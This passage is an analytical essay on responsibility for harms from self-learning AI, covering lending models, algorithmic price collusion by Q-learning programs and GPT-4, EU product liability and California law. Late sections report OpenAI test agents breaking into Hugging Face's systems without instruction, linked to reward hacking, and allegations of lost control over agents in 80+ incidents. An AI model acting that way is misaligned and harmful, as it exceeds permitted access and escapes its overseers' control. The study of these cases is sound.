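One answer to the problem of many hands is to hold the whole organisation responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group with settled ways of forming views and making decisions can be an agent in its own right. A company can know things that no single employee knows. One team may have noticed that the simulator contains few freelancers, and another that the model refuses most of them. Neither team knows enough to see the problem, but the company has both facts and could have arranged for the teams to share them.

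If punishment requires suffering, as Sparrow claims, it's hard to see how anyone could punish a company either. But unlike a machine, a company acts through people who can understand a criticism, feel ashamed, and change its procedures. Unforeseeable harm is a bigger problem for blaming the organisation. If nobody inside the company had any of the relevant facts and no reasonable procedure would have uncovered them, the company has the same excuse as its engineers. Blaming the organisation can therefore solve the problem of many hands, but not Matthias's problem.

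Perhaps someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Lang and colleagues propose something similar for medicine, but with several parties sharing the responsibility. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system that is more accurate than the radiologist classifies it as benign. The radiologist accepts the system's classification, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues want the clinicians, the hospital, the programmers and the programmers' company each to take on some responsibility, although none of them is strictly to blame.

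People can volunteer to explain, apologise and make amends, but it is much less obvious that they can volunteer to be blameworthy. A hospital director doesn't become blameworthy for a radiologist's mistake by announcing that it is the director's fault. There is also a danger that the volunteer will be a junior employee who, by signing a form, has agreed to be a moral crumple zone. Lang and colleagues reduce this danger by including institutions and companies among those who take responsibility.

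Hardly anyone thinks that today's AI systems can themselves be morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees with Sparrow that there's no point in blaming something that blame can't affect, physically or mentally. But it leaves open whether future machines might be different, and describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same job. If the person still feels pain at the end, then something made of chips can feel pain. Even a machine that felt pain might not be responsible, though, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

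A developer can use reinforcement learning without supposing that a system deserves its low scores. Low scores make behaviour less likely, as punishment can, but they work on systems that show no sign of feeling anything. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that if a programmer can correct a system so that it won't repeat a mistake, preventing the mistake doesn't require blaming anybody. That is reassuring only if the correction works, and the repeated attempts to repair KataGo suggest that it sometimes won't.

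### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will do a terrible thing either way. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt, and each approach has drawbacks. Passing the choice to a machine may spare a person the guilt without shifting it to someone else. But society gets this benefit only if it accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

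One objection, suggested by Di Nucci's dartboard, is that someone has to tell the machine what to aim for. Whoever writes a rule for sharing out ventilators has already made the tragic choice, so the hospital has moved that choice from the bedside to a meeting some months earlier. This may still be an improvement, because the people at the meeting have time to think and don't have to look at the two patients, but they remain responsible for the rule.

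Danaher's argument also covers fewer cases than its title might suggest. It applies only where even a perfect decision would leave someone with a legitimate complaint. Refusing a loan to a translator who would have repaid it is a mistake rather than a tragic choice in this sense, because both of them would have been better off if the lender had made it.

### One refusal with three histories

Suppose the lender buys a model that trained itself on simulated applicants, and the model refuses the translator a loan. The translator had a 3% chance of defaulting and would in fact have repaid. The refusal could have at least three causes.

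In the scoring rule for a lending model, the developer means to set the penalty for a default at the value of the loan, but types in ten times that amount and never checks. At 10% interest, a loan is now worth making only if the chance of default is below 1 in 101, instead of 1 in 11. The model learns to refuse nearly everyone whose income varies.

In this case the developer is careful, and the penalty is correct. Tests on thousands of real freelancers showed that the model refuses 2% of good applicants, fewer than the lender's own staff did. The developer has told the lender this. The translator is paid in several small foreign currencies. None of the tests included this pattern, and the model treats it as a sign of trouble.

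The same careful developer tells the lender, in the model's manual, to switch off learning after the first month, but the lender leaves it on for a year. Early on, a few freelancers default, so the model starts refusing freelancers. It then gets no more repayment data from them, although most would have repaid.

Most of these philosophers don't discuss lending, but their principles suggest the following answers:

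| Position | Careless scoring rule | Careful developer | Learning left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The developer, for a faulty product | Nobody | The lender for ignoring the manual, but perhaps nobody for this refusal |
| Sparrow, if the model is merely unpredictable | The developer, for negligence | The lender, which accepted a known risk | The lender |
| Königs | The developer | Probably nobody, which matters little | The lender |
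| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | The developer, and the lender if it should have known | The lender, which knew that some refusals would be wrong | The lender |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | The developer, indirectly | Nobody, if the risk was acceptable | Whoever made the risk unacceptable, here mainly the lender |
| Kiener | Both must answer, and the developer is also to blame | Both must answer, though neither is to blame | Both must answer, and the lender is also to blame |

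Under Himmelreich's test, the lender would have had control in all three cases, because the model would have refused nobody if the lender had not used it. The test would not settle what the lender needed to know. Tigard would presumably expect us to find someone suitable to hold responsible each time through our ordinary practices. Danaher's argument would give nobody an excuse, because none of the three refusals was a tragic choice.

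Responsibility is easy to assign when the developer was careless. Nobody thinks that training a model on its own experience excuses a typing error in the reward function, and an investigator can find the error by reading the code.

In the case of the careful developer, the positions disagree less than the table suggests. The lender knew that about one good applicant in 50 would lose out, and it is responsible for deciding to accept that. But the decision was a good one, so there is little to blame it for. Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for this refusal, but the reason is that the developer and the lender took reasonable care. If they hadn't, being unable to predict the refusal would not have excused them. They should still tell the translator what happened and look at the application again. If they won't do this, they can fairly be blamed for that.

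Leaving the learning on is the case most like Matthias's elevator, but it's one of the easier ones to judge. The manual contained a warning, and lenders have long known about this kind of feedback loop, even though nobody could have predicted which freelancers the model would refuse in the eleventh month. It's harder to decide who at the lender should take the blame. The person who failed to change the setting may be a junior administrator who never saw the manual, while a manager decided nobody needed to review the model for a year. If the developer knew the model should stop learning after a month, it could have made the model stop automatically.

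## Who answers when pricing software learns to collude?

Pricing software can do harm that is profitable for its owner, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses money too and so has some reason to look for the mistake. If two neighbouring petrol stations each use a program that learns from its own results, both programs may learn to keep prices high. Managers who agreed to do this would be running a cartel and could go to prison in the United States. But when the programs learn it separately, there may be no agreement for a court to find.

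### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Both set a price in every round, and customers buy from one firm or from neither. The first firm's share of customers is

*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1],

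where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for people who buy nothing. A firm's profit is its share multiplied by its price minus 1.

The competitive price here is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price, and each makes 0.223 per round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and make 0.338 per round from each.

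A separate program sets each firm's price. It chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and has no information about the formula. The only past prices it keeps are the two from the previous round, which could be any of 225 pairs. For each pair, the program keeps an estimate of what each of its 15 prices would earn from then on, which makes a table of 3,375 entries. Profit in each later round counts for 5% less than in the round before.

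The program usually picks the price with the highest entry. Early in training it mostly picks at random, but by the millionth round it does so only about 2% of the time. After each round it updates one entry, by a method called Q-learning:

new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry for the new pair of prices).

Suppose both programs have been charging 1.78. Each firm sells to 41% of customers and earns 0.323 a round, which is worth 6.46 if it continues forever. But the first program's entry for cutting its price to 1.62 happens to stand at 6.48, so it cuts. Its share rises to 57% and its profit to 0.355, while the other firm's profit falls to 0.236. Suppose the best entry for the new pair of prices is only 6.20, because earlier cuts led to low prices on both sides. The updated entry is

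0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.44.

This is below 6.46, so the next time both firms are charging 1.78, the program will leave its price alone.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let the programs play until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They measured how far profit had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

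At a price of 1.78, the gain is 0.100/0.115, or 87%. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings tested, and was 85% in the one studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show collusion as economists define it. The programs may not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. In a working cartel, a firm that cuts its price loses money because the others retaliate.

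To test for this, the researchers took trained pairs of programs and forced one to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. The first program, free to choose again, priced slightly above that on average. In most cases, both returned to their original prices within five to seven rounds.

In the worked example, the cut to 1.62 earns an extra 0.032 at first. If the prices in the next round are 1.58 and 1.54, the program that cut first earns 0.246, 0.077 less than before the cut, so it has already lost more than it gained. In the main experiment, the response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

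Programs that gave little weight to future profits colluded much less. When each round's profit counted only 35% as much as the previous round's, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. Both results fit the idea that the threat of later losses keeps prices up.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same response to a price cut. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the other program cut its price, just as it did after an undercut, even though a cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more.

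They also calculated the most profitable plan against each trained partner. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best plan, which could keep changing prices over many rounds, would have earned an average of 17.5% more than the program did. The programs missed it because they stopped experimenting too early. On this account, prices stay high because neither program tries the moves that would lower them.

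Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their main sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other, and that on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered single price changes, after which the program returns to its usual strategy. When they trained five pairs of programs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had, the gain available from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

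The original study gives another argument that the programs punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do. The argument is fair, but it doesn't explain why the programs react the same way to a price rise. For these simple programs, the objection looks stronger than the reply.

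More advanced programs may behave differently. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tests neural networks that can set any price in a range and apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. In 36% of tests, each program ended up with a high price that was its best response to the other's strategy. Customers are worse off in either case, since a price of 1.78 is about 21% above the competitive price.

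### From the simulator to the forecourt

In a typical setting of the original experiment, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to learn, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Frick's programs needed about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years. That is still slow, but a large chain might tolerate it, especially if profits start rising before the programs finish learning.

Firms that train their pricing programs separately in simulators shouldn't expect them to collude on the first day, because the programs seem to learn a habit that works with one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, though the programs learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with learning switched off, new pairs lost 80% of the rise in price.

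Both programs in these experiments also used the same method and set prices at the same time, which real competitors may not do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) suggests that randomly varying when programs update their prices can reduce collusion.

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes appeared within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met that test.

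Stations that were doing well might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more profitable than it was. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the researchers, put the resulting rise in profit margins at about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no such rise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. (A margin is only a small part of the price. A station that made 8 cents a litre would make about 11.)

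This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station predict demand, because a station that adopted it alone should then have benefited too. The exact effect sizes are less certain, since Assad's earlier working paper reported 9% overall and 28% for markets with two stations.

After adoption, stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no quicker to match a rise. That looks more like a deliberate effort to discourage price cuts than anything the simple programs did. But a programmer could write a price-matching rule in one line, and the researchers couldn't see the code or tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it doesn't show that the software learned to do so on its own.

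### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market like the one above. Each model saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, and could not communicate with the other.

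The researchers tried two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. The first set repeated the emphasis on profit, and the second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were much higher under the first set, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either set without thinking about competition law.

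The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model set substantially higher prices as a result. Such sentences were rare in the original runs, so they can't fully explain the high prices there, but the experiment shows that worry about price wars can keep prices up.

Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model, and with firms that use different kinds of pricing program. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes related experiments in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets between them without communicating.

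These models do not train themselves the way the Q-learning programs do. Their weights stay frozen, and they may have picked up the idea of avoiding price wars from human writing. This makes the problem more urgent for a competition authority, because a shop could start using such a model tomorrow.

### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement between competitors. A gas station manager can usually keep prices high lawfully because the station across the road would match any cut, provided the two have no understanding about prices. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law either, even if prices then rise.

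Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities are lenient about tacit collusion partly because they believe it is very hard for people to achieve. Software that routinely achieved it would weaken that reason.

The law could instead prohibit certain pricing rules, whether or not anyone agreed to them. Clark and Ershov note that an investigator can examine a program's rules but not the rules in a manager's head. This works well when people wrote the program's rules, but when the program learned them, even complete access may not show whether it follows a prohibited one. The economists who studied the Q-learning programs could read every entry in every table, and they still disagree about whether the programs punish price cuts.

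### RealPage and the Atlantic City hotels

Courts have an easier task when competitors feed private data into the same software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech by Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, describes a November 2025 settlement that lets RealPage use only rental data that is at least a year old. The company may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it. The settlement still allows pricing software, because the department's objection is to the shared data.

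Glad compares such arrangements to a wheel, with the software as the hub and each customer as a spoke. An unlawful agreement among competitors also needs a rim, meaning an understanding among the customers.

In July 2026, a federal appeals court considered what could count as an agreement among competitors that use the same pricing software. Hotel guests in Atlantic City had sued several casino hotels and the supplier of Rainmaker, a program that recommends room prices. The hotels allegedly followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, according to a Chinese-language news report, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). A lower court had dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it because the hotels had allegedly supplied current private data, knowing that their competitors did the same, and then followed the program's advice (Morrison Foerster, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*, 2026). The guests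 still have to prove these allegations.

The same reasoning could apply to a language model. Glad gives the example of competitors who type confidential data into one model, knowing that its developer trains it on what users enter. But two stations whose separate programs read only the prices on each other's signs have no hub, and their managers may have no understanding of any kind with each other.

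### What the new state laws cover

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that an algorithm is "common" if it has two or more users and uses competitors' data. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm.

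The California Legislature's *AB 325* is broader than the RealPage settlement, but Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* observes that the law may add little in practice, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Its larger effect may be on procedure. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out that the firms acted independently, so more plaintiffs may get far enough to demand a firm's records.

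| Arrangement | Federal law | California's AB 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors knowingly pool private data in one program and follow its advice | A court may infer an agreement | Covered if there is a conspiracy or coercion |
| Competitors use the same program, which reads only public prices | Needs other evidence of an agreement | Covered if there is a conspiracy or coercion |
| Each firm's own program learns to keep prices high | Generally lawful without an agreement | Appears to fall outside the law |

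New York has a narrower law on software that recommends residential rents. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland has a ban in force and that 24 states are considering further measures. A law that banned a pricing method outright could cover learned collusion, since nobody would have to prove an agreement. The RealPage and hotel cases don't extend to it, because both depend on what competitors shared.

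### The seller, the station or no one

Suppose two gas stations each buy self-learning pricing software, from different companies. The managers never speak to each other, and two years later both stations' margins have risen by 40%.

The sellers chose how the programs learn, what they remember and which competitors' prices they read. Before selling a program, they can also run it against copies of itself and against other programs to check how it responds to price cuts. Since the 2020 experiment, no seller can reasonably claim that it couldn't have foreseen the risk. But collusion depends heavily on which two programs are paired, so a program could pass every test and still learn to collude with a competitor's program that its seller has never seen. A company that supplies both stations has less of an excuse, because it can watch both sides of the market.

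The stations chose the programs, told them to pursue profit and kept the extra money. They can see their margins rising and can limit the prices the software sets. Glad argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, and calls "The model did it" only "the beginning of the next question". This argument is strong against a manager who knowingly uses software to do what would be illegal to do directly, but weaker against one who bought an ordinary product and checked it sensibly. The German results suggest that a station's margin doesn't rise until its neighbours adopt the software too, so no single manager's decision was enough to cause the harm.

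It's also hard to say what that manager should have done. A court that ordered the station to charge a competitive price would have to calculate that price from costs and demand that change daily.

Under present law, probably no one is liable, and drivers pay the higher prices. This responsibility gap is unusual because the people who escape blame also keep the proceeds. It is better to start with the stations, since they have the money and the pricing records. It seems reasonable to make them explain a sustained rise in margins and show that they looked for its cause, without treating them as a cartel. The software's sellers should have to show what tests they ran. If a station learns that its program is responding to price cuts in this way and leaves it running, its claim that it didn't intend to collude becomes much less convincing.

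An authority could also try to lower prices without blaming anyone, for example by requiring programs to update at random times or by making firms retrain them. Firms might have to retrain them often, because the programs in the original experiment quickly learned to collude with new partners.

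## Who must pay when a self-trained system causes harm?

Drivers who overpay at the two petrol stations probably can't recover anything, because competition law requires an agreement and nobody made one. Someone injured by a self-trained machine has a better chance of compensation. In many countries, a court can make the manufacturer of a defective product pay without proof that anyone was careless, and the European Union is about to extend that rule to software that learns.

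Suppose a company sells a robotic lawnmower that learned to steer in a simulator and goes on learning in each customer's garden. The mower's reward favours finishing quickly. After four months in one garden, it no longer slows down beside a hedge, because it has never encountered anything there. A freelance translator who lives next door reaches under the hedge for a dropped phone. The mower destroys the phone and injures the translator's hand, and the translator can't type for six weeks.

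### Proving that somebody was careless

Under fault liability, the translator has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Both are difficult to show here. The company chose the reward, built the simulator and left the learning on, but it may have had a good reason for each decision. If it also tested the mower in thousands of simulated gardens with children, pets and reaching hands, a court could well find that it took reasonable care, and the translator would then get nothing.

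Even if the translator finds a careless act, such as a simulator with hardly any people in it, the company can reply that a better simulator might have produced the same habit. Suppose careful training would have led to two such injuries a year for every 10,000 mowers, and careless training led to three. The chance that carelessness caused this injury is then one in three. English and American courts normally require a chance of more than one in two, so all three victims would lose, even though the company's carelessness injured one of them.

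Strict liability applies whether or not the company was careful, so the victim doesn't have to connect a careless act to a habit that nobody chose. If three injuries per 10,000 mowers cost €20,000 each, the company can cover them by adding €6 to the price. It has to estimate how often mowers injure people, but not predict which mower will do so or why. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines is therefore much weaker against strict liability than against blame.

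The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company that has taken reasonable care pays for no accidents under a negligence rule, so it has no financial reason to consider selling fewer mowers or switching off their learning after sale. If it pays for every injury, it has to compare that cost with what the learning is worth. The usual objection is that companies don't collect the full benefit of their products either. If a diagnostic program prevents ten deaths for each one it causes, its developer might have to pay for the death it causes without earning anything extra for the ten it prevents, and might withdraw it.

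### The translator's hand under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and no court has applied it yet. Germany's government, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek damages from the state for the delay.

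Assume the translator's country is on time and the mower is new. The translator didn't buy the mower, but the directive protects anyone it injures. Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs inside the mower or on the company's servers, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If another firm supplied the learning software and that software was defective, the translator can claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the bill. (Free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a business is exempt.)

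The translator must show that the mower was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Under Article 7, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to Recital 32, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide judges without binding them, but this one makes it hard for a company to avoid liability by arguing that nobody foresaw the behaviour. A warning in the manual wouldn't protect the company either, because listing an unsafe product's dangers doesn't make it safe.

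This is still not liability for every accident. People can reasonably expect a lawnmower not to speed up towards a hand, but it is less clear what they can expect of a program that looks for tumours. If the program misses 5% of tumours and good radiologists miss 10%, a patient whose tumour it missed may struggle to show that it was defective. A court that compares the program with radiologists, or with other programs, is asking something close to the old question of whether the developer did a reasonable job.

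### Evidence about a habit in the weights

The directive helps claimants considerably with proof. Once the translator has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile documents specially, and the court can require it to present them in a form people can understand. For example, the company might have to chart how the mower's speed beside the hedge changed over four months.

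The court must presume that the mower was defective if the company doesn't disclose what it should, if the mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If the mower was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption seems especially suited to self-trained systems. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the translator only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't have to explain which features of the system make proof hard.

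The company can rebut each of these presumptions, for example by showing that the neighbour was steering the mower by remote control. It may have less to disclose than the translator hopes if nobody kept a copy of the software as it was on the day of the injury. Courts should presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the law doesn't require logging for many products. A company could therefore gain by keeping poor records, unless judges treat missing records as a failure to disclose.

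### Two defences, and one that has mostly gone

Under the 1985 directive, the company could have argued that the mower was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous later. The new directive keeps that defence except when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms as an example. A company that can still send updates to its mowers keeps that control.

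Even if a mower learns offline and can't receive updates, its maker's argument that it gave up control on the day of sale looks weak. Recital 50 treats software that the manufacturer supplied as within its control, and the ability to develop the habit was in the mower from the start.

The company's best remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. It must prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere would not have revealed it, so it can't plead that its own engineers hadn't read the research. The result depends heavily on how a court describes the defect. The court might describe it as a habit of speeding up beside this particular hedge, which nobody could have discovered before the habit existed. Or it might describe a tendency to lose caution wherever nothing has happened for months, which an engineer could have found by simulating a summer of mowing.

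Philosophers similarly disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to be blameworthy. The broader description seems the better reading of the directive, since the narrower one would excuse nearly every product that learns and leave recital 32 with little effect. Member states can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products under the old directive and may keep their rules. A country that wants to remove it now must limit the change to particular kinds of product and show that it serves a public interest.

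Learning can also extend how long the company stays liable. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale. Under recital 40, if continuous learning substantially changes a product, it counts as newly made available, and a new ten-year period starts when the change happens. An older mower that changes enough after 9 December might therefore come under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. So a company that correctly predicted what its mowers might learn may not face a new ten-year period, though it remains liable until the original one ends.

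The law treats a business as a manufacturer if it changes someone else's product this much, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies or uses it commercially. This could apply to a gardening firm that retrains a fleet of mowers on its own.

### What the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
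|---|---|---|
| The injured hand | Yes | Personal injury |
| Six weeks of lost fees | Yes | A financial loss that results from the injury |
| The phone, used for work and private calls | Yes | The exclusion is for property used only for work |
| A client's translation stored only on the phone | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| The neighbour's damaged mower | No | The defective product itself |
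| A loan that the translator should have received | No | Pure economic loss |
| Overpriced petrol | No | Pure economic loss |

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. The directive also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own, although other laws may cover them. So under the directive, the same translator could recover several thousand euros in lost fees from the maker of the mower but nothing from the maker of the lending model, even if both makers had been equally careless about how their systems trained themselves.

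### The law that bars one excuse

California courts have imposed strict liability for defective products since 1963, though it remains unsettled when software by itself counts as a product. Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, applies to any kind of claim against a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section's main provision, that "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

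The section creates no new right to compensation, and it leaves defendants free to dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A company can't argue that its model caused the harm by itself, but it can still argue that no careful developer would have expected such harm. In a negligence case the two arguments may be hard to tell apart. The section is most useful against a defendant who claims that the machine's decision breaks the chain of causation between the company and the victim.

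In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without any instruction to do so. On 29 September, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

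Self-training is at most background to this case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses reward hacking and misalignment in training, so trial-and-error learning may have encouraged the behaviour. But that doesn't show that the models learned it from data they had made themselves, and LASST's case doesn't depend on whether they did.

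Much of that case concerns human decisions. Constantin recounts LASST's allegation that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. In Matthias's elevator example, by contrast, the manufacturer had no warning of the particular delay.

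LASST has problems of its own. It wasn't the victim, and Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show an injury, and it points to dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects. It seeks no damages, only legal fees and court orders that would, among other things, forbid OpenAI to access computers without permission, directly or through its agents. A victory would therefore not settle how much a developer must pay for harm like this.

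OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December, so no court has yet said how section 1714.46 applies to an agent that its developer did not direct.

Four nonprofits followed in November with a suit under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues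 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking the profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count the violations very differently, but an order to surrender profits or change its testing would probably matter more to the company.

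### Whose knowledge counts?

LASST relies on a Californian computer crime law that covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. Even if section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, LASST still has to show that somebody at the company knew enough. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

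Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 an error on its side cut the exchange off from outside prices. A trading firm, B2C2, had a program that offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, whenever it couldn't find enough orders to calculate a sensible price. The exchange's software was automatically closing the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth around 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

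Quoine argued that the customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which can make a contract void. But the two programs had made the contracts without any person watching, and a program doesn't know things in the legal sense. The majority therefore considered whether the person who wrote B2C2's program knew that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept such a price, and wrote the program to take advantage of that. The judges looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing until the trades took place. By four to one, they found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won on the contract.

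The majority's method in *Quoine* depends on the program being deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The trial judge had remarked that the law might have to develop differently for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Determinism isn't quite the right dividing line, though, because a neural network with frozen weights can be deterministic even though no person wrote the rule it follows. The method worked in *Quoine* because the programmer had typed in the figure of 10 and could explain to a court why.

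Suppose B2C2's program had instead learned, by trading against copies of itself in a simulated market, that offers at absurd prices are sometimes accepted when other orders disappear. If its developer had never thought about a price of 10 bitcoin, a court looking at what the developer knew would find nothing, and B2C2 would keep the money. Traders would then have a reason not to examine what their programs had learned, because the less the developer knew, the safer the owner would be from liability.

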